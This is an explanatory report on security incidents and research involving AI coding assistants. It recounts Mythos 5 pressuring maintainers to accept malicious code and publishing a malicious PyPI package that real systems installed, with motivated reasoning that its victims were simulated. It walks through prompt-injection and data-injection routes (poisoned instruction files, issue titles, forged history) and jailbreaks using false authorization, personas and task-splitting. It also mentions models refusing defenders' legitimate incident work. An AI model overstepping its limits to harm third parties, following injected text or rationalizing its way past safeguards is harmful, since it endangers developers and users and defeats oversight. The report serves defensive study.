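The project's maintainer refused the change. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process, "while continuing to pressure the maintainers", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Accepting the change would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers, The Hacker News reported.

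The faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened. AISI says that agents acted similarly in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. AISI also found one such run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

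#### What Anthropic and AISI concluded

Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that both the model's conduct and the test's design were at fault. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, found that the model often reached this conclusion on poor grounds. For example, it treated a CLAUDE.md instruction file in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such a file for their coding assistants.

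Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning" toward finishing the task, but say they do not know enough about Mythos 5's training to explain where that reasoning came from.

Both organizations replayed the incident with simulated tools to see what would have stopped the model. Järviniemi and colleagues paused it just before it submitted the harmful code and edited its summary of its work so far. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the model continued the attack in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

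Anthropic got a different result by intervening earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Similar evidence made little difference once the attack was well under way. Anthropic suggests that the model inferred from the record of its previous actions that someone had approved them. If so, a warning is most useful before an agent has committed to a plan.

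Mythos 5 had already carried out a successful supply-chain attack in a separate test. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first described this as closer to an operational failure, because the model had said it was in a simulation. Anthropic later decided it had relied too much on what the model said about its own beliefs.

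#### Whether it could happen in ordinary use

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the filters in its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents it examined, including the PyPI attack, and that the second model that reviews actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. AISI, however, says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is outside testing.

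To see whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for Anthropic's later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were 1% or lower. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of samples its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

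Better training may partly explain the low rates for the later Anthropic models, but those models were also much more likely to recognize that they were being tested. In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both sets of tests showed an improvement, but their results for the same two models differ too much to give a reliable estimate of how often those models would attack a real project.

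## Assistants hijacked by text they read

Mythos 5 used prompt injection when it tried to get other people's coding assistants to run harmful code. This attack needs very little preparation because it requires only text that an assistant will probably read, not a stolen token, an altered extension or access to training data.

### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The sequence contains both the developer's request and everything the assistant has gathered. Markers show where each part begins, but these are tokens too, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it was trained to. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no structural boundary separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

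Databases once had a similar weakness. Someone could type a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site would pass it to the database, which would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. As Maloyan and Namiot put it, instructions and data pass through the same neural pathway.

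An assistant can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because developers want it to obey a rule about tabs in AGENTS.md and follow the setup steps in a library's documentation. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can use the same neutral language as these instructions, for example by describing a harmful action as a debugging step that comes before the other work.

### Where hostile text gets in

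Instruction files are especially useful to an attacker because the assistant already treats them as guidance. Developers copy these files from public collections, outside contributors can propose changes to them, and malicious code can create them. NVIDIA describes a library that checks whether Codex is running it and, if so, writes an AGENTS.md file. The instructions in that file have Codex add a five-minute delay to programs without mentioning the change in its summaries. This attacker can already run code, but the injection hides the sabotage among the assistant's ordinary edits.

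Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack on developers who connect an assistant to GitHub with a token that covers both their private and public projects. A stranger opens an issue claiming that fixing the bug requires reading certain files. The assistant then reads private files and includes their contents in a reply or a proposed change.

Outsiders also write pull requests, which propose changes to a project's code. If an agent reviews them automatically, an attacker may be able to steal the build pipeline's credentials or influence the agent's verdict on malicious code.

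Documentation can lead to the same result even when a developer is trying to be careful. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, built an attack that begins when someone asks an AI agent to assess the security of a third-party library. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack of this kind in which the attacker uses the README, the introductory text file in nearly every project, to present a script as the project's security checker. The agent then runs the script as part of the assessment. Some configuration files make Claude Code ask whether the user trusts the folder, but a README does not.

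Tool output includes web pages, chat messages and anything else the assistant fetches. According to Liu and colleagues, hidden instructions on a website could make the assistant in versions of Cursor before 2.0 run commands without approval. Another editor, Windsurf, put file names into the model's prompt, so even a file name could carry an attack.

An injection becomes more dangerous if the assistant can change its own settings. Maloyan and Namiot summarize IDEsaster, a research project that found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI programming tools, including Cursor, Copilot and Codex. One of the Copilot flaws let an attacker use an issue or code comment to make the assistant turn on automatic approval. Later injections could then run commands without the developer's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn the setting on.

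The damage also depends on whether the assistant is running on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline. Researchers have tested both settings.

### Poisoned rule files on a developer's machine

Liu and colleagues built a testing system, AIShellJack, to measure how often an assistant carries out injected commands. They wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of intruders' methods. In each test, they loaded a poisoned rule file (a type of instruction file) and gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary task in one of five real codebases. The system recorded the commands the assistant executed, so writing harmful text alone did not count as a success.

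Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Both products were vulnerable, and the programming language made little difference. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and whichever model Cursor chose in its automatic mode.

The assistants could also adapt the attack to the machine. One received an injected instruction to find cloud credentials and started searching the whole disk, then switched to the user's home folder because the full search was inefficient.

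Removing the assistant's terminal access did not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could still write the harmful command into source code that the developer would later run.

These rates come from tests that favored the attacker, because the poisoned file was already in place and the assistant was supposed to follow it. The tests also used 2025 versions of the products. The attack worked across several models and codebases, but the rates are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would follow instructions in a stranger's comment.

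### Automated reviewers in build pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that review contributions without a person approving each run. The researchers created temporary GitHub projects, submitted hostile contributions and let the real workflows process them. Agents of this kind are common. A search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's agent, although a mention does not show that outsiders can start it.

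The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and ran each one five times. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against every provider.

The most serious attacks used instruction files. To review a pull request, the pipeline downloads the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the contributor has added. The agent loads that file as the project's own guidance before it starts the review, so the contributor can in effect set the rules for reviewing their own code.

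In one scenario, the researchers added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a CLAUDE.md file saying that another team was responsible for checking that kind of code. Claude did not report the flaw. When the researchers submitted the same module without the file, Claude found the flaw.

In another test, the researchers tried to steal the Gemini workflow's access key by putting the same instruction in either the pull request's description or an instruction file. The attack failed in all five runs against each Gemini model when the instruction was in the description, and succeeded in all five when it was in the file. The researchers had changed this workflow's trigger so that outside contributions could reach the project's secrets, a change that projects may make to get fully automatic reviews.

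The number of attacks that succeeded against each model also shows the difference:

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
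| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the table, but the number of runs was small. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack with no successes in five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. They also reported the flaws to the providers, so some results may be out of date.

Changes to the workflow blocked many of the attacks without any change to the model. Of nine attacks that arrived through pull requests, three stopped working when the pipeline no longer left its GitHub token on disk, and none of the five legitimate reviews were affected. Limiting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files, the format of most instruction files, left only two attacks working but also disrupted one legitimate review. To block those two attacks, the researchers had to limit automatic reviews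 to a list of trusted contributors.

### False information in place of instructions

An attacker can also hijack an assistant by giving it false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model reads into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. The text of a GitHub comment is untrusted, but the name of its author is trusted because GitHub supplies it. The model responds to an attacker's text almost as if it were part of the instructions in an ordinary prompt injection, and almost as if it were part of the trusted data in what the paper terms "agent data injection".

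Suppose a developer asks an assistant to review a pull request and merge it if the code is safe. The assistant first reads the description. The attacker has formatted part of it to look like a record of the assistant fetching the code and receiving a harmless version. The assistant treats this as its own history, so it merges the real, malicious version without looking at it.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but did not report how often it worked. They also got all three assistants to run a stranger's command by making it appear to come from the project's maintainer. The assistants asked for approval before acting, but the reasoning they showed relied on the forged information, so a user could easily have approved the action.

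In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections and 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2. A filter designed to detect prompt injection caught none of the 108 data injections.

These percentages do not carry over directly to coding. Isbarov and colleagues found that AgentDojo failed to predict 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in their live tests on real pipelines, and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. Still, the large gap between 0.2% and 49.1% suggests that a model can become very good at refusing injected instructions while remaining easy to deceive about facts.

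### The Cline release

The rogue release of the coding assistant Cline in February 2026 probably began with prompt injection. On 21 December 2025, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the project set up a Claude-based agent to sort new issues on GitHub. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users:

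1. The attacker puts instructions in the title of an issue, which goes directly into the agent's prompt. In Khan's own copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed a package containing Khan's code in every test.
2. The attacker's code is now running on a machine with limited permissions and no publishing tokens. But the machine shares a cache, which stores downloaded dependencies to speed up later builds, with the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker displaces the genuine files in the cache and plants altered ones.
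3. The nightly workflow loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, which steals the publishing tokens. These tokens also work for Cline's regular releases.
4. The attacker uses a token to publish a new version of Cline, and developers install it.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials.

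On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change besides the version number was an install script that added the open-source agent OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to The Hacker News (2026), though the number of people affected may have been smaller.

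The consequences were minor because OpenClaw is not malware and the script did not start its background service. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who published the release or how they got the token. Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. The issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but Khan could not confirm that the intruder had used it. If the intruder did use it, hijacking one assistant led to the distribution of another that had been tampered with.

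A model that resists one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to a more plausible one. None of the three Claude models in the GitInject experiments followed hostile text in an issue or pull request, but Opus 4.5 followed the title in Khan's tests every time. That title made the installation sound like a routine requirement for the agent's work.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports another attempted attack outside the laboratory. On 22 October 2026, the company said it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. It traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering notes.

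Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a website could have put it there without the user clicking anything, since browsers can save files to the Downloads folder automatically. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. The attack also requires the user to start an assistant in that folder, perhaps to organize its contents.

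It is also unclear what the package would have done. The instructions used a macOS program to start the installation, but David notes that the campaign behind function-color delivered Windows malware. Forever blocked the installation before any code ran, so the case is evidence that someone tried the attack, not that it worked.

Forever then tested the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated environment. Forever reported that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. The file also made Codex change its general settings, so the attack would have continued in later sessions in other folders. For Claude Code, Forever wrote its own instruction file, which exposed a login token in about half of the tests. The two attacks were different, so the results are not a fair comparison of the products.

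Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company sells software for monitoring AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Forever's customers are probably not typical, and the figure counts customers rather than individual developers.

The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as intended. This seems too generous, since an assistant could require the user's approval before following an instruction file from the internet, as operating systems do before running a downloaded program.

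### Whether better training can solve the problem

Liu and colleagues argue that the cause is "architectural, not behavioral", and that filters and training will therefore remain fragile until assistants can separate instructions from data. Maloyan and Namiot reach a similar conclusion in their January 2026 review of 78 studies. They report 42 attack techniques and 18 defenses in the abstract, but 31 and 12 in the list of contributions. They did no experiments.

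Their best evidence comes from earlier research on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a defense and keeps revising the attack until it works. The developers of one detector, PromptGuard, had reported that fewer than 3% of attacks got past it, but 91% of adaptive attacks did. At least 78% of adaptive attacks got past each of the six defenses compared. Real attackers can also revise their attempts, so testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks will tend to make it look better than it is.

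The argument for training is that newer models have improved a lot. Maloyan and Namiot report that SecAlign, which trains a model to put the user's instructions first, reduced the success rate of attacks from 96% to 2%. GPT-5.2 achieved its 0.2% in AgentDojo without any additional defense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports, but it also says the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

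GitInject supports both sides. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once an assistant has loaded a stranger's instruction file as trusted, the model cannot tell that the project's owner did not write it. Yet Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted those attacks. A model can sometimes recognize a suspicious instruction without knowing who wrote it, and training can improve that ability. That ability helps less when the instruction is plausible, like the one in Khan's issue title.

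A low success rate can also be misleading. GPT-5.2's 0.2% means about two of the 935 attacks worked, and an attacker who discovered which two could use them repeatedly. The AI Now Institute's researchers consider this kind of weakness serious enough to question whether AI agents can ever be suitable for safety-critical and national security uses. That is a stricter standard than most software companies apply to their tools, but a company whose assistant holds publishing tokens might reasonably adopt it.

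Data injection is also a problem for the training argument, because the model is not disobeying its user. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, so the 49.1% figure may fall. But the attack exploits the same lack of a boundary as ordinary injection, which supports the view that training addresses attacks one at a time without fixing the underlying weakness.

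Agents can be designed to keep the two kinds of text separate, but this makes them less useful. CaMeL uses one model to plan the work and another, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. Its strictest version also tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts how the agent can use it. In Choi and colleagues' tests, this version stopped every data injection, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defense.

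Some structural changes have much smaller drawbacks. A build pipeline could load instruction files only from the version of a project that its owners have already accepted, which would block the most serious attacks in GitInject. This change would not have protected Cline, whose agent had to read strangers' issues to do its job. Cline removed the agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and be unable to run commands.

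## Jailbroken assistants

An attacker who can instruct an assistant directly doesn't need to hide instructions in a bug report or a web page. The main obstacle is then that developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as one to write a program that steals passwords. A jailbreak happens when whoever is instructing a model gets it to do something it was trained to refuse.

This definition leaves out two things that people often call jailbreaks. Turning off an assistant's approval prompts is not a jailbreak, because those prompts come from the program around the model and the model's training stays the same. Making a harmful request that the model would carry out anyway isn't one either, since there is no refusal to overcome.

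Coding assistants usually get their instructions from a user, but malware can also give them instructions. In August 2025, malware in Nx, a popular npm package, started the coding assistants on its victims' machines and prompted them to look for secrets.

### How the attacker took over Nx

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects. Developers were downloading it about 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

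The attack began with a mistake in the project's build pipeline. On 21 August a contributor added an automated check on the titles of pull requests. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reports that Claude Code probably wrote the check. It inserted each title into a command without making sure the computer would treat the title as plain text, so anyone could run a command in Nx's pipeline by putting it in the title of a pull request.

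In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) explains why the maintainers' response fell short. They removed the check from the main version of the project almost as soon as they learned of the problem, but an outdated branch still contained it, and the attacker probably used that branch. They also did not see how anyone could use the check to steal the project's secrets, because it had no access to them. However, it had permission to start other workflows, including the one that published Nx. On 24 August the attacker used it to run an altered copy of the publishing workflow, which sent the npm publishing token to an outside address.

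The Nx attack route resembles the one Khan described for Cline, which also began with a title. Nx's pipeline executed the title directly, so the attacker did not have to manipulate a model.

The attacker published the first harmful version at about 10:32 p.m. UTC on 26 August and the last one about two hours later. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) counts 19 harmful versions across eight packages. Reports differ on how long they were available. By Kurmi's timeline, npm removed the harmful versions of Nx after about four hours and 12 minutes. The commonly reported figure of five hours and 20 minutes is the time until one of the project's owners revoked the compromised account's access. npm removed further harmful versions of related packages the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began.

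Some victims were compromised that night by opening VS Code, without choosing to install Nx. An editor extension called Nx Console downloaded and ran the newest Nx release just to check its version number.

### What the malware stole

The harmful versions used an install script to run a credential-stealing program, which Google calls QUIETVAULT. It worked on Macs and Linux machines but shut itself down on Windows. It collected the user's GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and cloud keys.

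The program then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the data, but anyone else who found the repositories could download it. The program also changed the victim's terminal settings so that each new session would try to shut down the computer.

The security company Wiz collected much of the leaked data and used it to warn victims. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attack exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 unique secrets that researchers verified. More machines were probably infected, because the program could upload data only if the victim was logged in to GitHub's command-line tool.

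GitHub hid the repositories on the morning of 27 August, but that did not disable tokens that people had already copied. A day later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub then revoked most of them, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% were valid.

This delay made a second wave possible. From 28 August, someone used the stolen tokens to make private repositories public. This exposed more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organizations. One organization had over 700 repositories exposed. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in the newly public code. On 31 August, two more compromised accounts were used to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organization.

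Wiz contacted more than 50 of the worst-affected organizations, and the great majority said this was the first they had heard of it. The attacker had put the evidence in employees' personal GitHub accounts, where their employers had no reason to look.

### How much the assistants added

The malware used ordinary code to take tokens and environment variables, and was meant to use AI assistants to find other secrets. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with their approval checks turned off, and instructed them to list files that might contain secrets. Ordinary code then read the listed files and added their contents to the upload.

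Many early reports listed SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the stolen data. In the code that researchers published, the malware could steal those files only if the assistants' search found them, so the reports described what the malware targeted more than what it stole.

According to Wiz, the search failed at every stage. Only about half of the victims had any of the three assistants. Some assistants could not start properly because the user had run out of credit or had a login problem. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which used Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it restricts itself to the project folder by default. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

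The AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. It took more than 20,000 files from 225 users, but these contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets, less than 5% of the 2,000 secrets leaked in total. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency. The second wave relied on GitHub tokens, which the malware had collected without using the AI assistants.

The attacker seems to have noticed that the search was unreliable, because the instruction to the assistants changed several times during the night. McCarty identified four versions and ran each of them on a Mac with Claude and Gemini:

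| What the instruction asked for | Success with Claude | Success with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 0% | 100% |
| Text files, for a supposedly authorized security test | 100% | 50% |
| Text and configuration files, with no reason given | 20% | 0% |
| Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

These percentages come from a handful of attempts on one machine, and "success" means only that the assistant produced a list of files. With the security-test version, Claude listed 181,071 files, most of which would have been useless to a thief. Claude refused the search for wallets as potentially malicious every time, but many of the later failures happened because the assistant could not look or write outside its current folder.

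In McCarty's tests, Claude always accepted the claim that a request was part of an authorized security test, but Wiz found that mentioning penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into a system) led assistants on victims' machines to refuse. Wiz's data is the better guide to the actual attack because it covers many machines and presumably a wider range of models and settings. McCarty's tests are more useful for showing that one assistant can respond differently to the same request.

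It is unclear why the attacker used AI. A short conventional program could have searched for wallet files by name, even on machines without an AI assistant. McCarty thinks the attack did less damage because it relied on prompts that often failed. Wiz suggests that AI offered flexibility and a chance of avoiding detection, since security software may not flag a familiar tool for reading files.

### Jailbreak, hijacking or misuse of a tool

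The malware in the Nx attack opened a new assistant session and supplied its instructions as the user's own request. The attack was not a hijacking, because the malware did not need prompt injection.

Turning off the approval checks was not a jailbreak either, because developers can choose that setting when they want an assistant to work without interruption. The malware ran with the user's privileges, so it could use the same setting. Approval prompts protect a user from an assistant's mistakes, but they offer little protection from a program that can start the assistant with any settings.

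Whether the instructions amounted to a jailbreak depends on the version. Gooding and colleagues point out that the search for wallets included nothing to get around the models' refusals. Gemini carried it out without refusing, and when Claude refused, the attempt failed. This version was therefore misuse of an installed tool rather than a jailbreak. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) quotes McCarty comparing the technique to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own.

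The version with the false authorization comes closest to a jailbreak. The attacker invented a reason for the search, apparently to make a model more willing to help. Claude accepted this version in McCarty's tests after refusing the search for wallets. But the attacker had also changed the target from wallets to ordinary text files, so the tests don't show which change led Claude to accept.

The last two versions are harder to classify. Each contained a request for a list of text or configuration files, which a developer might also make while tidying up a project. A model that complies has not clearly broken any rule, because only the malware's next step made the request harmful. Better refusal training might have stopped more of the wallet searches, but a model that refused to list configuration files would be a poor coding assistant.

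The Nx attack mostly misused a tool with its checks turned off, and it included one probable jailbreak attempt. Blocking the install script would have prevented all of it, including the token theft, which did far more damage than the rest.

### Attackers who jailbreak assistants for their own work

The clearest jailbreaks involve attackers who use their own accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and then threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code helped the criminal break into networks and collect credentials, analyzed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

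The criminal kept standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file. Outsiders can use this kind of file to hijack someone else's assistant, but this assistant had not been hijacked, because the instructions were its user's own.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a campaign by GTG-1002, which it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They also divided the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked routine on its own.

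Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each intrusion. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because Anthropic published few technical details. Claude also made the work less efficient by claiming to have found credentials that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to verify its results.

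Other attackers give the model a false persona. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a hacking group, UNC2814, that had Google's Gemini model play a senior security expert to get help finding flaws in internet routers and file-transfer software. Real security experts do the same tasks, so the false story was hard to detect.

The Android spyware PROMPTSPY also uses a persona. It contains a prompt that gives Gemini a harmless role and then asks for help operating the phone's screen. As with Nx, the malware's developer had to write the deception in advance and hope that the model would accept it.

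The same Google report describes a Claude Code skill containing information from more than 85,000 real software flaws. Attackers were trying it out to make a model better at finding new flaws. The skill adds to the model's knowledge but doesn't overcome a refusal, so it is not a jailbreak, and security researchers could use it for legitimate work.

#### Thousands of credentials in six hours

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them to attack others. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The AI then planned and built a system that scanned for vulnerable computers and stole thousands of passwords and keys from them in under six hours.

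The AI fixed technical problems as they came up and changed internet addresses without help from the attacker. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that the attack traffic appeared legitimate because it came from the first victim's systems.

EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that Google, which investigated the case, did not name the attacker or the first victim, give an exact number of stolen credentials, or explain what happened to them afterward. These omissions make the case harder to judge. News accounts do not mention the model refusing any requests. The attacker may have jailbroken it, used a model that seldom refuses, or given it instructions that it would follow without a jailbreak. The case is good evidence that assistants can speed up an attack, but weaker evidence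 about jailbreaking.

### What refusals are worth

Some of the best evidence on refusals comes from attackers' own records. Assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor save logs of conversations on the user's computer, and Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected many belonging to suspected criminals. Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* concludes that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection". The attackers usually just claimed to own the target or called the work a bug bounty (a program in which a company pays people to find flaws in its software), and did not need advanced techniques.

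In one log, a user wanted to send misleading account notices to tens of millions of people, and the model objected that this was close to phishing. The model dropped its objections after the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were past customers. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses had come from other companies.

Refusals can also come too late. A person who controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions asked a model for a tool to test a home network's resistance to floods of traffic. The model wrote most of the tool before it identified a possible intent to attack other people. It then resisted requests for repairs and improvements, which Talos notes made the tool a constant effort to maintain.

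An attacker can also switch to another model. A Spanish-speaking criminal spent a long time trying to convince one model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without refusing. In at least one case, the resulting attack copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, an attacker can avoid the model's developer. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a hacking group linked to China, of running such a model on cloud systems it had broken into, which hid its requests from the companies that sell AI models. Attackers can also combine open-weight models with commercial ones. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*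 (Otto, 2026) describes a system that used leading commercial models alongside locally hosted ones.

Splitting up the work may be the hardest tactic for a model to counter, because a model asked only to identify the software on a server can't tell whether the next agent will repair it or attack it. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow job and neutrally worded instructions. None of the agents was given the overall goal. Talos found little or no sign of refusals, even though the operators broke into several organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

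Talos' evidence, however, is biased toward people who kept using AI long enough to leave substantial logs. Someone who asked for malware, was refused and gave up would be much less likely to appear in the collection. The logs can provide evidence that refusals fail against determined attackers, but they can't be used to estimate how many casual attackers refusals discourage.

Even within the collection, models sometimes kept refusing. They often asked inexperienced users for proof that they had permission to test a company's systems. One model agreed to look for flaws but refused to change anything on the live system. Users sometimes got past these objections by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

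Refusals are probably more useful against malware like the Nx program than against a person. That malware had a fixed instruction and could not reword it when Claude refused, whereas a person can rephrase the request or start again. If Claude had refused at random, at a rate of one in four, a second attempt would have reduced the failure rate to about 6%. The refusals were not entirely random, since Claude refused to search for wallets every time in McCarty's tests. But rewording the request can get around a consistent refusal too, and malware could also be programmed to try several wordings.

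#### What refusals cost defenders

Making models refuse more often would also affect the people who protect software, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers. In one disputed case, researchers got models to fix insecure code and then turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. According to a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, this did not bypass the models' safeguards, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. By the definition used here, that is right if the models were never trained to refuse such requests, even though a test for a flaw can also help someone exploit it.

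Refusals may also hinder the response to an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team asked leading models to help reconstruct the attack, but Claude Opus and Fable refused, according to *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post published by Onyx Digital Intelligence. Onyx drafted the post with Claude, though the post cites Hugging Face's own incident report.

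Some malware contained requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons, Riley reports. The attackers probably hoped that an AI security scanner would refuse to process the file and so miss the harmful code below the requests. A scanner can avoid this by treating a refusal as a warning sign instead of skipping the file.

### Bans, classifiers and detection

Companies that run AI models supplement refusals by monitoring each account's activity over time, which may reveal an attack even when each request looks harmless. Anthropic banned the accounts behind both of its 2025 cases. After GTG-2002, it also built a classifier, a separate program that screens activity for similar misuse, and shared technical details with other organizations. But the criminal behind GTG-2002 had already attacked at least 17 victims. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign,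 banning accounts as it found them.

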